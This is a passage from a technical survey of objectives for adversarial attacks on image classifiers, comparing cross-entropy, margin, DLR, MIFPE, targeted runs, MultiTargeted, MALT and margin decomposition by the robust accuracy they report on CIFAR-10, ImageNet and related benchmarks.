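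Yu and Xu compared the losses using 100 iterations of PGD with momentum and a shrinking step size. The table gives the robust accuracy for five of their classifiers, the first four on CIFAR-10 and the last on ImageNet. The final column gives each classifier's lowest robust accuracy on the RobustBench leaderboard, which came from combinations of attacks with at least 4,900 iterations.

| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | Lowest known |
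|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural level sets | 79.12% | 40.07% | 45.10% | 40.06% | 39.77% |
| Hypersphere embedding | 61.43% | 55.35% | 56.21% | 53.85% | 53.74% |
| TRADES | 55.21% | 53.94% | 54.11% | 53.22% | 53.08% |
| Fast adversarial training | 45.75% | 45.81% | 46.89% | 43.57% | 43.21% |
| Adversarially trained ResNet-50 | 32.16% | 32.24% | 32.80% | 29.60% | 29.22% |

MIFPE gave the lowest figure of the four losses on every classifier tested, and usually came within half a point of the lowest known figure on CIFAR-10. The margin loss did better than cross-entropy on 16 of the 19 CIFAR-10 classifiers with an L∞ budget, and slightly worse on the other three. On the classifier with enormous logits, the margin loss already solved the problem, and MIFPE added almost nothing. MIFPE's larger gains over the margin loss came on classifiers with ordinary logits.

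Yu and Xu found T = 1 by experiment. In July 2025, Yu, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks*, derived a value for it. They assume that rounding can change the computed gradient by at most a fixed amount. The error then matters least, relative to the gradient, when the part of the gradient that narrows the gap between the two highest logits is as large as possible. While the label is correct, the size of this part is proportional to

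g(t) = (t/Δ) · (1 − p_y)

where t replaces T, and p_y is the true class's probability after rescaling. If t is small, the first factor is small. If t is large, p_y approaches 1 and the second factor vanishes. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best value, t*:

t* = Δ · B · (B − 1) / (−S)

B is the sum over all classes of exp(t(z_j − z_y)/Δ). S is the same sum with each term multiplied by z_j − z_y, so it is negative. Both depend on t, so the attacker has to solve the equation numerically.

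For the cat image, t* is about 1.14, where g(t) is only 1% larger than at t = 1. With two classes, t* is about 1.28 whatever the logits are. So the value of 1 that Yu and Xu found by experiment was already close to the best for such cases, and large improvements were unlikely.

An evaluator loses little by keeping T = 1 instead of recomputing t* at each step. On the CIFAR-10 classifiers, recomputing t* lowered robust accuracy by 0 to about 0.2 points, and many of the differences were a few hundredths of a point, or a few images out of 10,000. On both ImageNet classifiers, recomputing t* made the attack slightly weaker. Yu and colleagues used a single random seed, so differences this small may not be repeatable.

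### Is floating-point error the root cause?

Yu and Xu argue that floating-point error is a fundamental reason why attacks with cross-entropy overestimate robustness. The 2025 paper calls it the "root cause", though neither paper claims it is the only cause. They distinguish underflow, which rounds a tiny number to zero, from ordinary rounding, which changes a number slightly.

The evidence for underflow is strong on the classifier with neural level sets, where most of the gaps Δ are far above 103.3 and either dividing the logits or switching to the margin fixes the attack. But underflow can't explain why MIFPE improves on cross-entropy by 2.0 points on the TRADES classifier, where Δ is never above 10, or by 7.6 points on the classifier with hypersphere embedding, where Δ is below 1.

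Yu and Xu attribute these gains to reduced rounding error. In 16-bit arithmetic, they found that the relative error in the gradient was smallest, and the attack strongest, when T was about 1. On images where cross-entropy failed and MIFPE succeeded, the margin under cross-entropy quickly fell almost to zero but then stayed positive, which they attribute to rounding error growing near the boundary.

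Yu and Xu's own test of precision is evidence against rounding as the explanation. They repeated the attack on the TRADES classifier in 16-bit, 32-bit and 64-bit arithmetic. Moving from 32 to 64 bits makes rounding about 500 million times finer, so it should have removed nearly all of any harm from rounding. But the result of ordinary PGD hardly changed, and the attack's strength still depended on T in much the same way. Yu and Xu conclude that higher precision is not a practical remedy. A simpler reading is that rounding was not the main problem on this classifier.

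Another possible explanation is that rescaling the logits changes how cross-entropy divides its weight among the competing classes. In the cat image, dog has 88% of the competitors' weight under ordinary cross-entropy, 73% under MIFPE and 100% under the margin. A very small T weights all the competitors almost equally, which encourages class drift, while a large T puts nearly all the weight on the strongest. Rescaling has this effect at any precision, so it can explain why the 64-bit results followed the same pattern.

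The scale of the logits can also explain why cross-entropy stalls near the boundary. Suppose the logits are 3.0 for cat, 2.9 for dog and 2.5 for truck. Cross-entropy gives dog only 60% of the competitors' weight, although a small push towards dog would change the label. MIFPE divides the logits by the gap of 0.1, which raises dog's share to 98%. As the gap closes, MIFPE becomes almost identical to the margin loss, while cross-entropy still pushes partly towards truck. Hypersphere embedding keeps the gaps small everywhere, so cross-entropy would have this weakness throughout the attack, and MIFPE's gain there was unusually large.

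Other experiments also suggest that restoring the gradient is not enough. Tramèr and colleagues attacked the defence that replaces cross-entropy in training. The classifier's highest logit was typically near 0 and its other logits were near −200. Dividing the logits by a large constant lowered accuracy under attack only from 24% to 18%. Dividing by 100, for example, would prevent underflow, but a competing class with a logit of −195 would then have only about 10% more weight than one at −205. The margin loss puts all its weight on the class at −195, and Croce and Hein used it to reduce the accuracy of a classifier with this defence to under 1%.

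Lee and Chandrakasan also found that aiming for the second most probable class generally worked better than dividing the logits. For the cat image, minimising the cross-entropy for dog gives weights of (−0.867, 0.883, −0.016), nearly those of the margin. Like the margin, this objective restores the gradient and determines which class to raise, whereas dividing the logits only restores the gradient.

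However, MIFPE usually beat the margin, so concentrating on a single competitor is not always best. Yu and Xu also varied the number of logits that could influence the gradient from three to ten, and found that using more of them made the attack on the TRADES classifier stronger. To exclude a logit, they scaled up all the logits until its probability underflowed, which also changed the weights of the remaining classes. Still, the result suggests that it helps to consider several competitors at first, perhaps because the highest-scoring one is not always the easiest to reach. MIFPE considers several when the input is far from the decision boundary and concentrates on one when it is close.

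No experiment has completely separated the two explanations. A researcher could do so by varying the precision while holding each competitor's share of the weight fixed, then doing the reverse. On present evidence, underflow explains the largest failures of cross-entropy, and the division of weight among competitors explains most of the smaller ones better than rounding does.

Even the best scaling sometimes fails. On a CIFAR-10 classifier that Ding and colleagues trained, the 2025 version of MIFPE reduced robust accuracy to 47.05%, only 0.6 points lower than ordinary cross-entropy did. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack reduced it to 39.76% using a combination of attacks, including runs aimed at individual wrong classes.

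## Choosing between one non-targeted run and a set of targeted runs

An evaluator who counts any wrong label as a success can still aim each run at a particular wrong class. With ten classes, nine runs could each try to raise the score of a different wrong class above that of the true class, and the evaluator would count the image as broken if any run changed the label. This takes longer than one run with the margin, but it often finds adversarial examples that the single run misses.

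### Three objectives with the same best result

An attacker who aims at one wrong class, t, can compare it with the true class alone or with every other class, as Carlini and Wagner do in their targeted hinge. These are the two options beside the margin, all written so that the attacker minimises them (and without the hinge's floor, −κ):

| Objective | Formula | Negative when |
|---|---|---|
| Margin | z_y − max_{i ≠ y} z_i | Any wrong class scores higher than y |
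| Pairwise gap | z_y − z_t | t scores higher than y |
| Targeted hinge | max_{i ≠ t} z_i − z_t | t scores higher than every other class |

With truck as the target, they have these values for two versions of the cat image:

| Logits (cat, dog, truck) | Label | Margin | Pairwise gap | Targeted hinge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1) | Cat | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| (3, 4, 3.5) | Dog | −1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |

The pairwise gap and the targeted hinge are equal as long as the true class has the highest logit. They differ only once a wrong class other than t has the highest logit, so an evaluator who stops at the first wrong label can use either. The back-and-forth between competing classes that Andriushchenko and colleagues suspected in their targeted attack can begin only after that first wrong label.

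The margin is the smallest of the pairwise gaps. The lowest margin within the budget is therefore

min over δ of min over t of (z_y − z_t) = min over t of min over δ of (z_y − z_t)

because the order of two minimisations makes no difference. On the left, the attacker makes one search and compares all the classes at every step. On the right, the attacker searches separately for each class and keeps the best result. If every search were perfect, the two methods would break exactly the same images. When they give different robust accuracies in practice, the cause is the search and not the goal.

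### How the nearest competitor can mislead the search

Gowal and colleagues call the method of separate searches MultiTargeted. It is ordinary PGD, except that each restart minimises the pairwise gap for a different wrong class. They explain its advantage with a classifier that has one input and three classes. The following numbers fit their example, with an allowed change δ between −1 and 1:

| δ | −1 | −0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
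|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gap to dog, 2 − 1.5δ | 3.5 | 2.75 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |
| Gap to truck, 2 + 3δ | −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |
| Margin | −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 1.25 | 0.5 |

No allowed change makes dog overtake cat, but δ = −1 makes truck overtake cat. An attacker who minimises the margin from a random start at δ = 0.5 increases δ, because dog is the strongest competitor there. The run ends at δ = 1, with a margin of 0.5 and the label still correct. To make truck overtake cat, the attacker would have to go back through δ = 0, where the margin is 2, and a method that only lowers the margin won't do that.

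A non-targeted run succeeds if it starts to the left of zero, which happens half the time. At least one of two random restarts therefore succeeds with probability 1 − 0.5², or 75%. MultiTargeted targets dog in one run and truck in the other. The truck run reaches δ = −1 from any starting point, so MultiTargeted always succeeds.

Gowal and colleagues also illustrate a more extreme case, in which truck becomes the strongest competitor only near the left end of the range. Two restarts with the margin then succeed only 25% of the time, so each restart succeeds about 13% of the time. At that rate, even 20 restarts would all fail about 6% of the time.

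### The theorem for linear classifiers

In a linear classifier, each logit is a weighted sum of the pixel values plus a constant, so the gap between any two logits is also linear. The L∞ and L2 budgets each allow a convex set of images, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. A linear function on such a set has no false minima, so an attacker who keeps going downhill reaches the lowest value. The margin is the smallest of several linear functions and can have false minima, like the one at δ = 1.

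Gowal and colleagues proved that, if the classifier is linear and the allowed set is convex, MultiTargeted finds an optimal attack within K − 1 restarts, where K is the number of classes. The theorem also assumes that the attacker targets every wrong class and takes enough steps for each run to finish. A second version requires the classifier to be linear only within the budget. Ordinary PGD has no such guarantee, whether it uses the margin or cross-entropy, because its result depends on where it starts.

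Robey and colleagues' three-class example is a linear classifier, so the theorem covers it. The pairwise gap for class 3 is −x₂ − x₁, which doesn't involve class 2, so the tie between the two competitors has no effect. A run aimed at class 3 goes straight to the successful change, (0.57, 0.57).

Gowal and colleagues generated a million random linear classifiers, each with one input and with weights and constants between −1 and 1, to see how often the margin fails. They considered only cases in which some allowed change produces a wrong label. With three classes and two restarts, PGD succeeded in 96.16% of these cases and MultiTargeted in all of them. PGD always succeeded when allowed changes could produce either wrong label, but 92.39% of the time when they could produce only one.

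With more classes, PGD again did worse when fewer of them were reachable. Gowal and colleagues call a small number of reachable classes the hallmark of a good classifier, so the margin is most likely to be misleading on the classifiers that look most robust. The percentages are weak evidence about image classifiers, which have thousands of inputs and weights that are far from random.

### When the classifier is not linear

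For a deep network, the argument still works if the set of all logits the attacker can produce is convex, but this isn't guaranteed. Gowal and colleagues construct two cases with a non-convex set that differ only by a slight shift of the input. In the first, the margin reaches the best attack from more starting points than the pairwise gaps do, while in the second the pairwise gaps do better.

Their experiments suggest that the difference depends on how close to linear the network is. They gave PGD and MultiTargeted the same number of gradient steps on each classifier and tuned PGD's settings, including its loss:

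| Classifier | Robust accuracy with PGD | Robust accuracy with MultiTargeted |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues | 44.51% | 44.05% |
| CIFAR-10, TRADES | 53.70% | 53.07% |
| MNIST, Mądry and colleagues | 88.21% | 88.43% |
| MNIST, Gowal and colleagues (larger) | 91.98% | 92.96% |
| MNIST, Gowal and colleagues (small) | 74.13% | 73.56% |

MultiTargeted was stronger on CIFAR-10 and weaker on the two larger MNIST networks. Gowal and colleagues measured how linear the networks were by comparing the logits' gradients at random points around test images. The CIFAR-10 networks behaved almost linearly, and the small MNIST network was closer to linear than the two larger ones.

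On the larger of the MultiTargeted paper's own MNIST networks, MultiTargeted with nine times as many restarts reached 92.05%, almost the same as PGD. An attack on such a network needs many starting points, and MultiTargeted has fewer for each class because it divides its runs among nine target classes. On the CIFAR-10 networks, extra restarts hardly improved PGD, and MultiTargeted with a single run per class beat PGD with hundreds of restarts.

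### Targeted runs with the DLR loss

Croce and Hein adapted their DLR loss to targeted runs. As before, the attacker maximises it:

Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

The numerator is the pairwise gap. The denominator uses the average of the third- and fourth-highest logits, so the loss needs at least four classes. With the third-highest logit alone, the loss would stay at −1 whenever t was in third place. If the cat classifier also had a ship class with a logit of 0, the denominator would be 5 − 0.5 = 4.5, and the loss would be −0.44 for dog, −0.89 for truck and −1.11 for ship.

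Croce and Hein compared APGD on the ordinary DLR loss, using five random restarts, to APGD on the targeted loss, using the nine most probable wrong classes as targets. The targeted runs gave a lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet; the exception was the k-winners-take-all defence. The difference was usually between one and four percentage points, but on one CIFAR-10 classifier it reached 12.5 points, with robust accuracy falling from 48.4% to 35.9%. On a CIFAR-10 classifier trained with Ding and colleagues' method, robust accuracy fell from 50.3% to 41.7%.

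On MNIST, the ordinary loss did better on six of nine classifiers, targeted runs did better on two, and the two tied on one. This agrees with what Gowal and colleagues found. The comparison slightly favours targeted runs, which got nine attempts per image against five for the ordinary loss. Gowal and colleagues matched the number of steps and found differences of about half a point on CIFAR-10, but on only two of the classifiers that Croce and Hein tested.

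For some attacks, fixing a target also reduces computation. FAB searches for the smallest successful change, and its non-targeted version needs the gradient of every class's logit at every step. Croce and Hein could not run that version on CIFAR-100 or ImageNet because it needs too much time and memory. The targeted version uses only the boundary between y and t, so the time and memory it needs per step don't grow with the number of classes.

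### A non-targeted run that almost matches targeted ones

Al-Najjar and Jelasity reported in *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD* (April 2026) that a small change to APGD recovers most of the benefit of targeted runs with the compute of a single non-targeted run. APGD computes one gradient before its main loop. In their simpler variant, this gradient comes from cross-entropy and all later ones from the DLR loss.

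That one gradient has a large effect because APGD's first step, in Croce and Hein's design, is twice the budget. Under the L∞ norm, the projection then leaves each pixel at one end of its allowed range, and the first gradient determines which end. Cross-entropy depends on every competing class, so it may give a better starting point than the DLR loss, which uses only the top three logits. This explanation would fit Gowal and colleagues' example, where the starting point determines which class the search follows, but Al-Najjar and Jelasity did not test it.

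Their stronger variant adds a few steps before the DLR loss takes over. At each one, the attacker takes the class with the tenth-highest logit as t and maximises the negative of the targeted DLR loss:

(z_y − z_t) / (z_(1) − (z_(3) + z_(4))/2)

Steps that increase this ratio bring several competitors closer to the true class before the DLR loss concentrates on the strongest, although the objective seems to reward a wider gap between the true class and t. While the image is still classified correctly, z_(1) is also the true class's logit, and lowering it shrinks the denominator proportionally more than the numerator. Suppose the true class has a logit of 5, the third and fourth classes average 2, and t, the tenth class, has −1. The ratio is 6/3 = 2. If the true class's logit falls to 4, the ratio rises to 5/2 = 2.5. Raising the logits of the third and fourth classes also increases the ratio.

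The attacker switches to the DLR loss when the tenth-ranked class stops changing for most of the images. Al-Najjar and Jelasity detect this from the first large jump in the share of images whose tenth-ranked class did not change from the previous step.

These are their results for four classifiers of the same architecture, with an L∞ budget of 8/255. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet. Each cell gives the robust accuracy and the time in seconds:

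| Dataset | Cross-entropy | DLR | Cross-entropy, then DLR | With the extra steps | Targeted DLR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 70.28% (272) | 68.23% (276) | 67.67% (276) | 67.44% (275) | 67.29% (1,938) |
| CIFAR-100 | 44.06% (213) | 39.59% (216) | 39.00% (215) | 38.94% (215) | 38.81% (1,241) |
| SVHN | 68.27% (732) | 66.21% (739) | 65.11% (739) | 64.72% (742) | 64.02% (4,965) |
| TinyImageNet | 37.43% (648) | 32.52% (647) | 31.44% (648) | 31.40% (648) | 31.28% (3,294) |

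On CIFAR-10, targeted runs took seven times as long as the stronger variant and lowered robust accuracy by a further 0.15 points, or 15 images in 10,000. Reversing the order of the losses, with DLR for the first gradient and cross-entropy afterwards, gave a robust accuracy of 69.55%, which is worse than DLR alone.

Al-Najjar and Jelasity tested twelve classifiers. The stronger variant's figure was always higher than that of the targeted runs, by 0.01 to 0.70 points. For the ordinary DLR loss, the difference was 0.23 to 2.19 points. On four of the classifiers, they gave the non-targeted attacks five restarts, which reduced the time saved to a little under half.

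The variant is a good choice for quick checks during development, but the study doesn't establish that it can replace targeted runs in a final evaluation. All twelve classifiers were wide residual networks, and eight came from the same earlier paper. Targeted runs didn't beat the ordinary DLR loss by much more than two points on any of them. A better test would be to run the variant on the classifiers for which Croce and Hein found differences of 8 to 12 points.

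### Which classes to target

With 1,000 classes, targeting every wrong class for 100 steps each would take almost 100,000 gradient steps per image. Evaluators therefore target only the wrong classes with the highest logits on the unaltered image, and Croce and Hein's AutoAttack targets nine. *RobustBench* still uses AutoAttack as its standard tool, according to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026). *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) lists APGD on the targeted DLR loss as one of AutoAttack's four attacks.

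A few targets bring much of the benefit. Using only the two most probable wrong classes as targets, MultiTargeted clearly beat PGD with the same number of steps on three of Gowal and colleagues' four CIFAR-10 classifiers. With two or more targets, it also beat PGD on all three of their ImageNet classifiers. The targets have to be probable classes, since Tariolle and Yger found that using a random target was much worse than using none.

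The evaluator can also stop working on an image as soon as one targeted run succeeds, so most of the computing time goes to images on which every run fails.

Targeting the nine wrong classes with the highest logits covers every wrong class on CIFAR-10, but on larger datasets it can miss the class that would have worked. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) shows two ImageNet images on which AutoAttack failed. Targeted attacks succeeded on both, one with the class that had the 18th-highest logit and the other with the class that had the 52nd-highest.

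The reason is that a high logit doesn't make a class easy to reach. Melamed and colleagues prove that, for a linear classifier, the wrong class that needs the smallest Euclidean change is the one with the lowest value of

(z_y − z_i) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_i‖

The numerator is the logit gap the attacker must close, and the denominator is the rate at which the attacker can close it. In the earlier example where truck had a lower logit than dog but was easier to reach, the scores are 2 for dog and 1 for truck. Under an L∞ budget, the same argument holds, but the denominator is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries.

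Their attack, MALT, computes this score for the 100 most probable classes and runs targeted APGD on the nine that score best. MALT ranks the classes once, at the original image, whereas Zhang and colleagues' attack re-estimates the nearest class as it runs. The ranking adds 100 backward passes, a small number next to the 900 steps of the targeted runs.

MALT lowered robust accuracy only slightly further than AutoAttack did, by 0 to 0.07 percentage points on four CIFAR-100 classifiers and by 0.02 to 0.06 points on five ImageNet classifiers. Scoring all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of 100 gave the same robust accuracy on the one classifier tested.

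However, AutoAttack also includes three other attacks, which may have succeeded on some images that its targeted APGD runs missed, so the top-nine rule alone could miss more than these differences suggest. MALT's more practical advantage is speed, since it matched AutoAttack's results with about 1,900 passes through the network per image instead of 9,700.

### What it costs to fix the target

An evaluator who tries several targets and accepts any success pays only for the easiest one. An attacker who must produce a particular label has no such choice. Carlini and Wagner measured the difference on undefended networks by comparing the easiest target for each image, a random one and the hardest one. The table gives the average size of the smallest change their attacks found. The L0 norm counts the pixels changed:

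| Dataset and norm | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, L2 | 1.94 | 3.47 | 6.03 |
| CIFAR-10, L2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, L2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| ImageNet, L∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |
| ImageNet, L0 | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |

The MNIST figures come from their comparison of objectives, using the logit margin. A random target required a change 1.8 times as large as the easiest target did, and the hardest target required a change 3.1 times as large. On ImageNet, where they sampled 100 classes to save time, the hardest target required a change about seven times as large as the easiest did under the L2 norm, but only 2.5 times as large under the L∞ norm.

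These ratios matter when an evaluator fixes the perturbation budget in advance. If the budget on MNIST were an L2 change of 3, an attack on the easiest target would succeed on a typical image, while an attack on a random target would often fail. Reporting the random-target result as robustness to any misclassification would make the classifier look much more robust than it is.

### What each kind of success means

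A non-targeted attack can succeed by causing a trivial error. ImageNet has 130 classes of dogs and their relatives, and an attack that turns one breed into another counts as much as one that turns a dog into an aeroplane. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) calls the confusion of two sled-dog breeds "uninteresting". To produce more serious errors, the paper introduces an attack that targets the class with the lowest predicted probability.

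In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet* (2021), Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues measured how common such errors are. They made adversarial examples on one network, tested them on others, and counted every wrong label as a success. Of 289,244 successful examples, 71% received a label that had been among the top five for the unaltered image. About 85% of the examples made from pictures of dogs and their relatives received another label from the same group, compared with the about 13% expected if the wrong labels were random.

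The exact shares may not apply to an ordinary robustness test. Ozbulak and colleagues used a budget of 38/255, almost ten times the usual one for ImageNet, and their examples had to fool a network other than the one they were made on. But an attacker who minimises the margin also starts with the most probable wrong class, which for an image of a dog is usually another breed.

Whether such errors should count depends on the purpose of the test. Carlini and colleagues give the example of malware detection, where a defender may care only about malicious programs that pass as harmless. For ImageNet, *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters* (2020) sorts the 1,000 labels into 11 broad groups and doesn't count errors within a group.

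An evaluator can build such a rule into the objective. Let G be the set of labels that do not count as errors, including the true one. The attacker then minimises

max_{i in G} z_i − max_{i not in G} z_i

which is negative exactly when a label outside G wins. If G contains only the true class, this is the margin. If G contains every class except t, it is the targeted hinge. For a picture of a husky with logits of 5 for husky, 4.8 for malamute and 2 for cat, the margin is only 0.2, but the distance to an error outside the dog group is 3.

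A claim of robustness is stronger when more kinds of error count as a successful attack. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) examines a defence whose designers claimed only that it resists targeted attacks, which is weaker than claiming that it resists non-targeted ones.

Adversarial logit pairing trains a network to give similar logits to an image and its altered version. Its designers reported that the network still labelled 27.9% of ImageNet images correctly under targeted attacks at a budget of 16/255. Engstrom and colleagues ran PGD for up to 1,000 steps with random targets and reduced its accuracy to 0.6%. Their attack produced the target label on 98.6% of images and another wrong label on 0.8%. A non-targeted attack reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

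Even the designers' narrower claim about the defence was therefore wrong, mainly because their attack had used too few steps. The designers replied that their figures came from different models, which they had not released.

Gowal and colleagues found a case where the choice of attack affected whether one defence looked better than another. Earlier researchers had trained two ImageNet networks against attacks with random targets, and one of the networks had extra layers that remove noise. That network looked more robust under both random-target attacks and ordinary non-targeted PGD, but the two were about equally robust under MultiTargeted. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the extra layers had made many wrong classes unreachable but left a few reachable, which is when an attack that follows the nearest competitor is most likely to fail.

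## Combining objectives and checking the result

No objective in the experiments so far was the strongest on every classifier. Using several objectives and counting every error found with any of them is safer than looking for a single better one.

### The probability margin on 29 classifiers

Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, tested four objectives on 29 adversarially trained classifiers from the top of the RobustBench leaderboard. (They revised the paper in March 2025.) One of the four was the probability margin, p_y − max p_i, which had often failed in the 2016 comparison by Carlini and Wagner. Each attack ran for 100 steps, with an L∞ budget of 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and 4/255 on ImageNet. These are the robust accuracies under PGD, first as averages and then for two of the ImageNet classifiers:

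| Classifiers | Cross-entropy | DLR | Margin | Probability margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 (10) | 70.55% | 68.64% | 68.58% | 68.26% |
| CIFAR-100 (8) | 41.14% | 38.36% | 38.21% | 37.74% |
| ImageNet (11) | 56.66% | 56.25% | 55.63% | 54.28% |
| A ConvNeXt-L network | 57.87% | 58.56% | 57.88% | 56.50% |
| A mixed classifier | 67.55% | 61.05% | 59.79% | 59.20% |

The probability margin gave the lowest figure on all 29 classifiers, and did so again with APGD. It beat the next best objective by 0.03 to 1.56 points, and the gap was usually largest on ImageNet.

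On the ConvNeXt-L network, the other three objectives were within 0.7 points of each other. On the mixed classifier, which combines the outputs of separate networks, cross-entropy was almost eight points worse than the margin. On the other ten ImageNet classifiers, cross-entropy was never more than 1.4 points behind the margin, and on three it was slightly ahead.

Xie and colleagues also ran PGD with MIFPE, which applies cross-entropy to rescaled logits, and with a scheme that changes the loss during the run. Both beat the probability margin on 28 of the 29 classifiers, by 0.3 to 0.8 points. The exception for both was the mixed ImageNet classifier, on which MIFPE was 3.3 points worse.

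### The probability margin combines two cross-entropy gradients

The gradient of a probability is the probability times the gradient of its logarithm. If c is the strongest competitor, then

∇(p_y − p_c) = p_y · ∇log p_y − p_c · ∇log p_c

An attacker who minimises the probability margin moves in the opposite direction:

p_y · ∇(−log p_y) + p_c · ∇(log p_c)

The first term is the gradient of the non-targeted cross-entropy loss, which the attacker increases. Following the second gradient lowers the cross-entropy loss of a targeted attack on class c. The gradient of the ordinary margin is the unweighted sum of these two gradients.

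For the cat image with logits (5, 3, 1), the weights are 0.867 and 0.117, so the non-targeted part dominates. On the boundary between cat and dog, the two probabilities are equal, so the weights are too, and the attack moves in the same direction as it would with the ordinary margin.

The attack pushes the logits for cat, dog and truck in the proportions (−0.217, 0.205, 0.012). Dog gets about 95% of the competitors' weight, which is between its shares under the two older objectives, cross-entropy (88%) and the margin (100%).

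Xie and colleagues credit this mixture for the objective's success. The explanation is plausible, because MIFPE also starts with several competitors and concentrates on one near the boundary, and it did well on the same classifiers. The balance between the two parts seems to matter little. When Xie and colleagues multiplied the competitor's probability by factors from 0.5 to 1.5, robust accuracy varied by at most 0.56 points on any of six classifiers.

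### Why the same objective did badly in 2016

Differences in classifier confidence could explain the conflict, since Carlini and Wagner tested undefended networks and Xie and colleagues tested adversarially trained ones. The probability margin has a tiny gradient when the classifier is confident, and undefended networks are usually very confident. In *Robust Models are less Over-Confident*, Grabinski, Gavrikov and colleagues (2022) compared 71 adversarially trained classifiers with undefended networks of the same architectures and found that the adversarially trained ones were generally less confident, even on unaltered images.

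A calculation shows how large the effect could be. The weight that the probability margin puts on the true class's logit is p_y · (1 − p_y + p_c). It has these values at the start of an attack and at the boundary:

| Logits at the start | Weight at the start | Logits at the boundary | Weight at the boundary | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 3, 1) | 0.217 | (4, 4, 1) | 0.488 | 2.2 times |
| (15, 3, 1) | 0.000013 | (9, 9, 1) | 0.500 | 38,000 times |

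Carlini and Wagner's attack used a single constant to balance the objective against the size of the change, but a constant that suits one image throughout the attack may not suit another.

High confidence would not have caused this problem in Xie and colleagues' attacks, because they used a fixed budget, with no distance term to balance, and their steps used only the signs of the gradient. Confidence can therefore explain the 2016 failures only together with the distance term, unless the gradient was so small that the computer rounded it to zero. Lee and Chandrakasan similarly warn that objectives built on softmax outputs can stall in attacks that minimise distance. With the logit margin, however, Carlini and Wagner's attack succeeded on every image for two small undefended CIFAR-10 networks.

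The optimiser is a less likely cause. Xie and colleagues repeated their attacks on six classifiers with Adam, which Carlini and Wagner had used. Every attack became weaker, but the probability margin was still the strongest of the four objectives.

The choice of target also affected success rates in the 2016 tests. With the change of variables, the probability margin succeeded in 80% of cases when the target was the easiest class for the image, 44% when it was random and 18% when it was the hardest. A non-targeted attack is closest to the easiest-class case, in which the logit margin always succeeded.

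Confidence, the distance term and the targets all differed between the two studies, and nobody seems to have varied them one at a time. A direct test would run fixed-budget PGD with the probability margin on confident, undefended networks. The closest existing test is an extra experiment by Xie and colleagues on CLIP, a network that matches images to captions. The two margins gave results within 0.03 points of each other at three budgets, but the experiment is inconclusive because they do not say whether this CLIP was adversarially trained.

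### When one half of the margin misleads the attack

The margin objective combines two aims, lowering the true class's logit and raising the competitor's. These can conflict because a change that lowers one logit may also lower the other. *Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes how one term's gradient can dominate the other's and send the attack in a poor direction.

Suppose a classifier has one input, which starts at 0 and which the attacker may move to any value between −2 and 2:

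| Input | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat logit (true class) | 6 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Dog logit | 6.5 | 3.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Margin | −0.5 | 2.5 | 2 | 1.5 | 1 |

Increasing the input from 0 lowers both logits, but it lowers the cat logit twice as fast. An attacker who minimises the margin therefore increases the input and finishes at 2, where the label is still correct. An attacker who only raises the dog logit decreases the input and changes the label shortly before reaching −2, even though the cat logit also rises on the way.

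A targeted run would not help, because dog is the only competing class and so the pairwise gap equals the margin. The MultiTargeted attack of Gowal and colleagues left robust accuracy at 66.30% on a defence called adversarial interpolation, although other attacks brought it below 40%.

Ma and colleagues measure the imbalance using only the pixels that the two terms push in opposite directions. Suppose the competitor's term pushes three pixels by (0.2, 0.5, 0.1) and the true class's term pushes them by (−0.8, −0.1, 0.3). The directions are opposite on the first two pixels. The true class's push is stronger by 0.6 on the first, and the competitor's is stronger by 0.4 on the second, so the imbalance ratio is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5. A high ratio is a reason for suspicion but does not measure robustness. One defence, MART, had a higher ratio than two others that turned out to be 11 and 34 points less robust.

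One cause appears to be label smoothing, which trains a network to give the wrong classes some probability, spread evenly. Ma and colleagues suspect that this flattens the gradients of the wrong classes' logits, so that the true class's gradient dominates. They trained the same network with and without smoothing and measured robust accuracy with PGD and with their own attack, margin decomposition:

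| Training | PGD | Margin decomposition |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary, with label smoothing | 10.86% | 0.00% |
| Adversarial | 45.32% | 44.70% |
| Adversarial, with label smoothing | 51.15% | 44.54% |

Under PGD, label smoothing seems to add 6 to 11 points of robustness. The stronger attack shows no gain.

### Optimising each term first

Margin decomposition splits each run of 100 steps into two stages. For the first 20 steps, the attacker in effect searches for a better starting point by optimising only one term of the margin. The attacker raises the strongest competitor's logit in one restart and lowers the true class's logit in the next. For the other 80 steps, the attacker minimises the whole margin.

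Ma and colleagues tested 17 defences on CIFAR-10. On six of them, margin decomposition lowered robust accuracy by more than two points below the best of four other non-targeted attacks. These are three of the six, with TRADES for comparison:

| Defence | PGD with cross-entropy | PGD with margin | Margin decomposition | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES | 54.98% | 55.07% | 52.74% | 52.54% |
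| Sensible adversarial training | 60.61% | 60.68% | 39.91% | 34.19% |
| Feature scattering | 69.35% | 69.56% | 42.16% | 36.65% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 73.05% | 73.12% | 45.07% | 36.46% |

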